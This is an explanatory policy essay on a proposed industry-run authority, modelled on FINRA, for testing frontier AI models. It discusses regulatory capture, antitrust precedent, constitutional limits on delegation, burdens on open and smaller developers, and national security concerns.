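The argument for giving this work to a private body starts with the government's weaknesses. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier, whose paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), lists several. The government has fewer AI experts than the developers, its procedures are too slow for the technology, and it may apply its rules arbitrarily. It is also poorly equipped to fund and organise the research needed for better tests. Other countries might accept an independent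 body's evaluations more readily than the American government's.

Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract good engineers and pay for large-scale tests. Civil service salaries cannot compete with those at leading developers, and testing a large model can take a lot of expensive computing power.

A private body can hire experts, but they cannot evaluate a model without access to it. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that companies currently decide for each release whether to give evaluators access, and they give it under confidentiality agreements. FINRA does not have this problem because firms must open their records to its examiners. The Authority could write a right of access into its membership contract, but the contract would bind a company only while it remained a member.

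Speed would also depend on how the members made decisions. An association that needs unanimous agreement can be slower than a regulator, as happened under the first EU disinformation code, when every signatory had to approve any change. The three founders should find it easier to agree than the dozens of companies in a general trade association would. If Meta and others joined, the Authority's standards would apply more widely but would probably be harder to change.

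Expert examiners would also need to agree on what counts as a pass. Two competent FINRA examiners checking whether a broker holds the shares its customers own should reach the same answer, but tests of AI models are less settled. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, results carry uncertainty that testers do not report, benchmarks stop being informative once models reach top scores, and a certificate can go out of date because the system changes after the test. An authority that certified models too confidently could make a dangerous one look safe.

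### Who would control the standards

An organisation is captured when it starts to serve the industry it should control. The standards body would begin that way, because its three founders would help choose both the standards and the leaders who apply them to the founders' models. Capture can also happen under a government regulator. The SEC supervised NASD throughout the years when dealers had too much influence over it.

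The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and an agency that gave low ratings could lose customers to a more generous one. Independent auditors of AI models could face the same pressure. If one qualified auditor finds serious problems in four of every ten models and another in one of every ten, a developer that can choose its auditor has a good reason to pick the second, even if the first is more accurate. The first may then become more lenient to stay in business. The Authority could avoid this by assigning auditors itself.

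The same article proposes a stronger separation. Neutral funders from outside the industry would pay the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could still fund shared testing tools, for example through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that maintains AI benchmarks. Evaluation would be a third, separate function. This would stop a company from paying to define the test it has to pass. The proposal leaves open who the neutral funders would be, and a foundation with a few large donors could have loyalties of its own.

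A public majority on the board is a weaker safeguard, though easier to arrange. In July, the article credited FINRA with having one and warned that public members' interests can shift over time. Four months later, FINRA asked to end the majority. An AI authority could write a public majority into its charter, but that would protect the public only if the founders could not later remove it alone.

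Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative was no common standard, since the White House had stopped working on its own body. Even a partly captured Authority would then be an improvement if it improved its weakest member's practices. This argument is weaker if the Authority makes legislation less likely. Steele (2026), in *AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but argues, from the history of financial crises, that they should never be all of it. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough.

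Both sides could test their predictions. If the Authority were preparing the way for regulation, its founders would support a law giving it public oversight once they had agreed on standards, as the White House had asked them to. If it were a substitute for regulation, they would cite it as a reason to delay such a law. Their trade associations' positions would be good evidence, since a company can praise a law in public while funding an association that opposes it.

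### Smaller and openly released models

In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he wanted guardrails too, and that the dispute was over who wrote them and whose interests they protected. Cohere had signed the EU code, which supports his claim that he wanted guardrails. That code also had problems with unequal access, but independent experts wrote it, and Cohere's largest competitors could not exclude Cohere from it.

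Common standards can hurt smaller companies through testing costs. If every new model needed a $10 million audit, a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of that revenue on one audit, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 10%. A thirty-day wait before release is also harder on a company with only one product and limited cash. The large companies could consider both burdens small enough to accept in return for less competition.

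The Authority could reduce this problem by applying the standards only to models above a capability threshold, as the reported plan seems to intend. Most small developers would then not have to pay for an audit. But if the founders set the threshold, they could also lower it just as a cheaper competitor caught up, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were responding to a new danger or to the competition. Publishing a fixed formula in advance would make such a change easier to notice.

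Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer add a safeguard after an incident or switch the model off, as a company that runs its model on its own servers can. This is a reason to test open models more carefully before release, so even a standard that treated open and closed models alike could place a heavier burden on open developers. A rule that required constant monitoring after release would be harder to justify, because developers who publish weights could not comply even if their models were harmless.

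李 reports a related worry that open developers might struggle to take part in writing the standards. The Authority could give them seats before their models reach the threshold. That would slow agreement, but it would also show whether objections to a proposed test came only from companies that stood to lose by it.

### Competition law

An agreement between three leading competitors attracts attention under American competition law, even if its purpose is safety. Technical standards are usually lawful because buyers benefit when products work together or meet a known level of safety. The danger is that companies use the standard-setting process to shut out a rival.

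A 1988 Supreme Court case concerned a private fire safety association that was considering whether its electrical code should permit plastic tubing for wiring, which competed with steel. Steel producers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the vote, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Many local governments adopted the code as law, so plastic tubing lost access to much of the market. The court held that the steel company that had led the campaign could not escape liability by describing the campaign as an attempt to influence legislation. An AI authority would be in a similar position if its founders wrote a test that only their own type of model could pass and large customers then demanded the certificate.

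A joint slowdown carries more antitrust risk. If three companies agree to hold back new models for six months, their customers have fewer choices and the companies face less pressure to cut prices. The companies would argue that the delay prevents accidents, but the Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument in 1978. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court did not accept that competition itself was unreasonable, and said that such an argument should be made to Congress.

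FINRA has more protection from competition law because the SEC supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to the fixed commissions that stock exchange members charged, since Congress had given the SEC power over them. For the companies, this protection is the most practical argument for government oversight. Without that oversight, an Authority could safely publish tests and certify auditors, but it would have to be much more careful about telling members when to release a model or refusing to deal with a company that disobeyed.

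The founders could lower the risk by keeping prices and commercial plans out of their discussions, giving reasons for each standard, and letting outsiders appeal. They could also leave each company to decide alone whether to delay a model that failed a test. The Authority would then enforce less, as the chemical association did when competition law discouraged it from punishing its members.

### Constitutional limits on delegation

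Giving the Authority legal power would solve some of these problems and create others. American courts allow Congress to give a private group the power to make binding rules for other people only if a public agency keeps control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed coal prices but a government commission decided on them.

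FINRA follows the second design, since the SEC reviews its rules and penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court still stopped FINRA from using a fast procedure to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought the expulsion was probably unlawful because it could destroy the firm before any public official had reviewed the decision. A similar authority for AI might therefore have to wait for a government review before it could bar a dangerous model, which would weaken the argument that private regulation is fast.

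The right to a jury is a second limit. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC must seek fines for securities fraud in a jury trial, not before its own judges. In Smith's case, the court that upheld FINRA's power over him also raised doubts about the lack of a jury, which InvestmentNews described as a hard question for how both organisations run their cases. If those doubts prevail, an AI authority modelled on FINRA could not count on fining companies through its own hearings.

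Frazier calls the practical case for private regulation serious but incomplete, because its supporters may overlook these barriers and the recurring failures of audited self-regulation. The barriers do not rule out private regulation. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme run by a private company, because the company advised and the federal communications regulator decided. An AI authority could likewise propose standards and test models while a federal agency decided which models companies could release. The agency would need enough experts of its own to question the authority's recommendations, or its approval would be a formality.

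The plan reported in September avoids the constitutional problem because a private body that binds only its members exercises no public power. For the same reason, it could not compel Meta to take part. Hassabis's original proposal, which made participation a condition of release, would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

### National security and foreign governments

The standards body Hassabis proposes would face a security problem that FINRA never had to deal with. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that an evaluator of frontier models will produce findings that need to be kept secret, such as a reliable way to make a model help with a cyberattack. Its early access to models from every leading laboratory would also make it one of the most attractive targets for foreign spies. If its own security were poor, spies could steal models from several laboratories, even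 those that protect their models well.

This is a good reason to leave the most sensitive tests with the government, which can classify the results and vet the staff. The Authority could then handle tests whose results it can publish. But if security agencies controlled too much of the work, outsiders would have to trust results they couldn't check, and companies could use secrecy to hide ordinary failures.

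Other governments might not accept the Authority's judgment. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to treat an American, industry-funded body as an arbiter of international standards. On 22 September, two days before The Information's report, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the EU code, so they would still have to satisfy the AI Office even if the Authority had approved a model. The companies would save money if the Authority and the AI Office used the same tests. The AI Office could accept the results without accepting the Authority's view of how much risk is tolerable.

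### Pledges with more signatories

Companies have been more willing to sign joint pledges than to submit to a common authority. Sixteen companies eventually accepted the White House commitments of 2023 and sixteen initially accepted the Seoul commitments, but only three were reported to be planning the Authority. The Dumfries House Principles of late 2026 also attracted a wide group, including Nvidia, even though its chief executive had opposed a new American regulator. A nonprofit had drafted the principles, so Nvidia could accept them without answering to an organisation that its customers controlled.

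These numbers are weak evidence that strict terms keep companies away. The Authority was still a plan, its founders may not have invited anyone else, and it was aimed at the few developers of the most advanced models. Microsoft's decision on whether to join will be better evidence. The company helped to found the Frontier Model Forum and its chief executive praised Hassabis's proposal, but the September reports did not name it among the Authority's founders. If Microsoft stays out once the Authority announces real sanctions, the sanctions would be a plausible reason. Joining before then would reveal little about how strict a body it is willing to accept.
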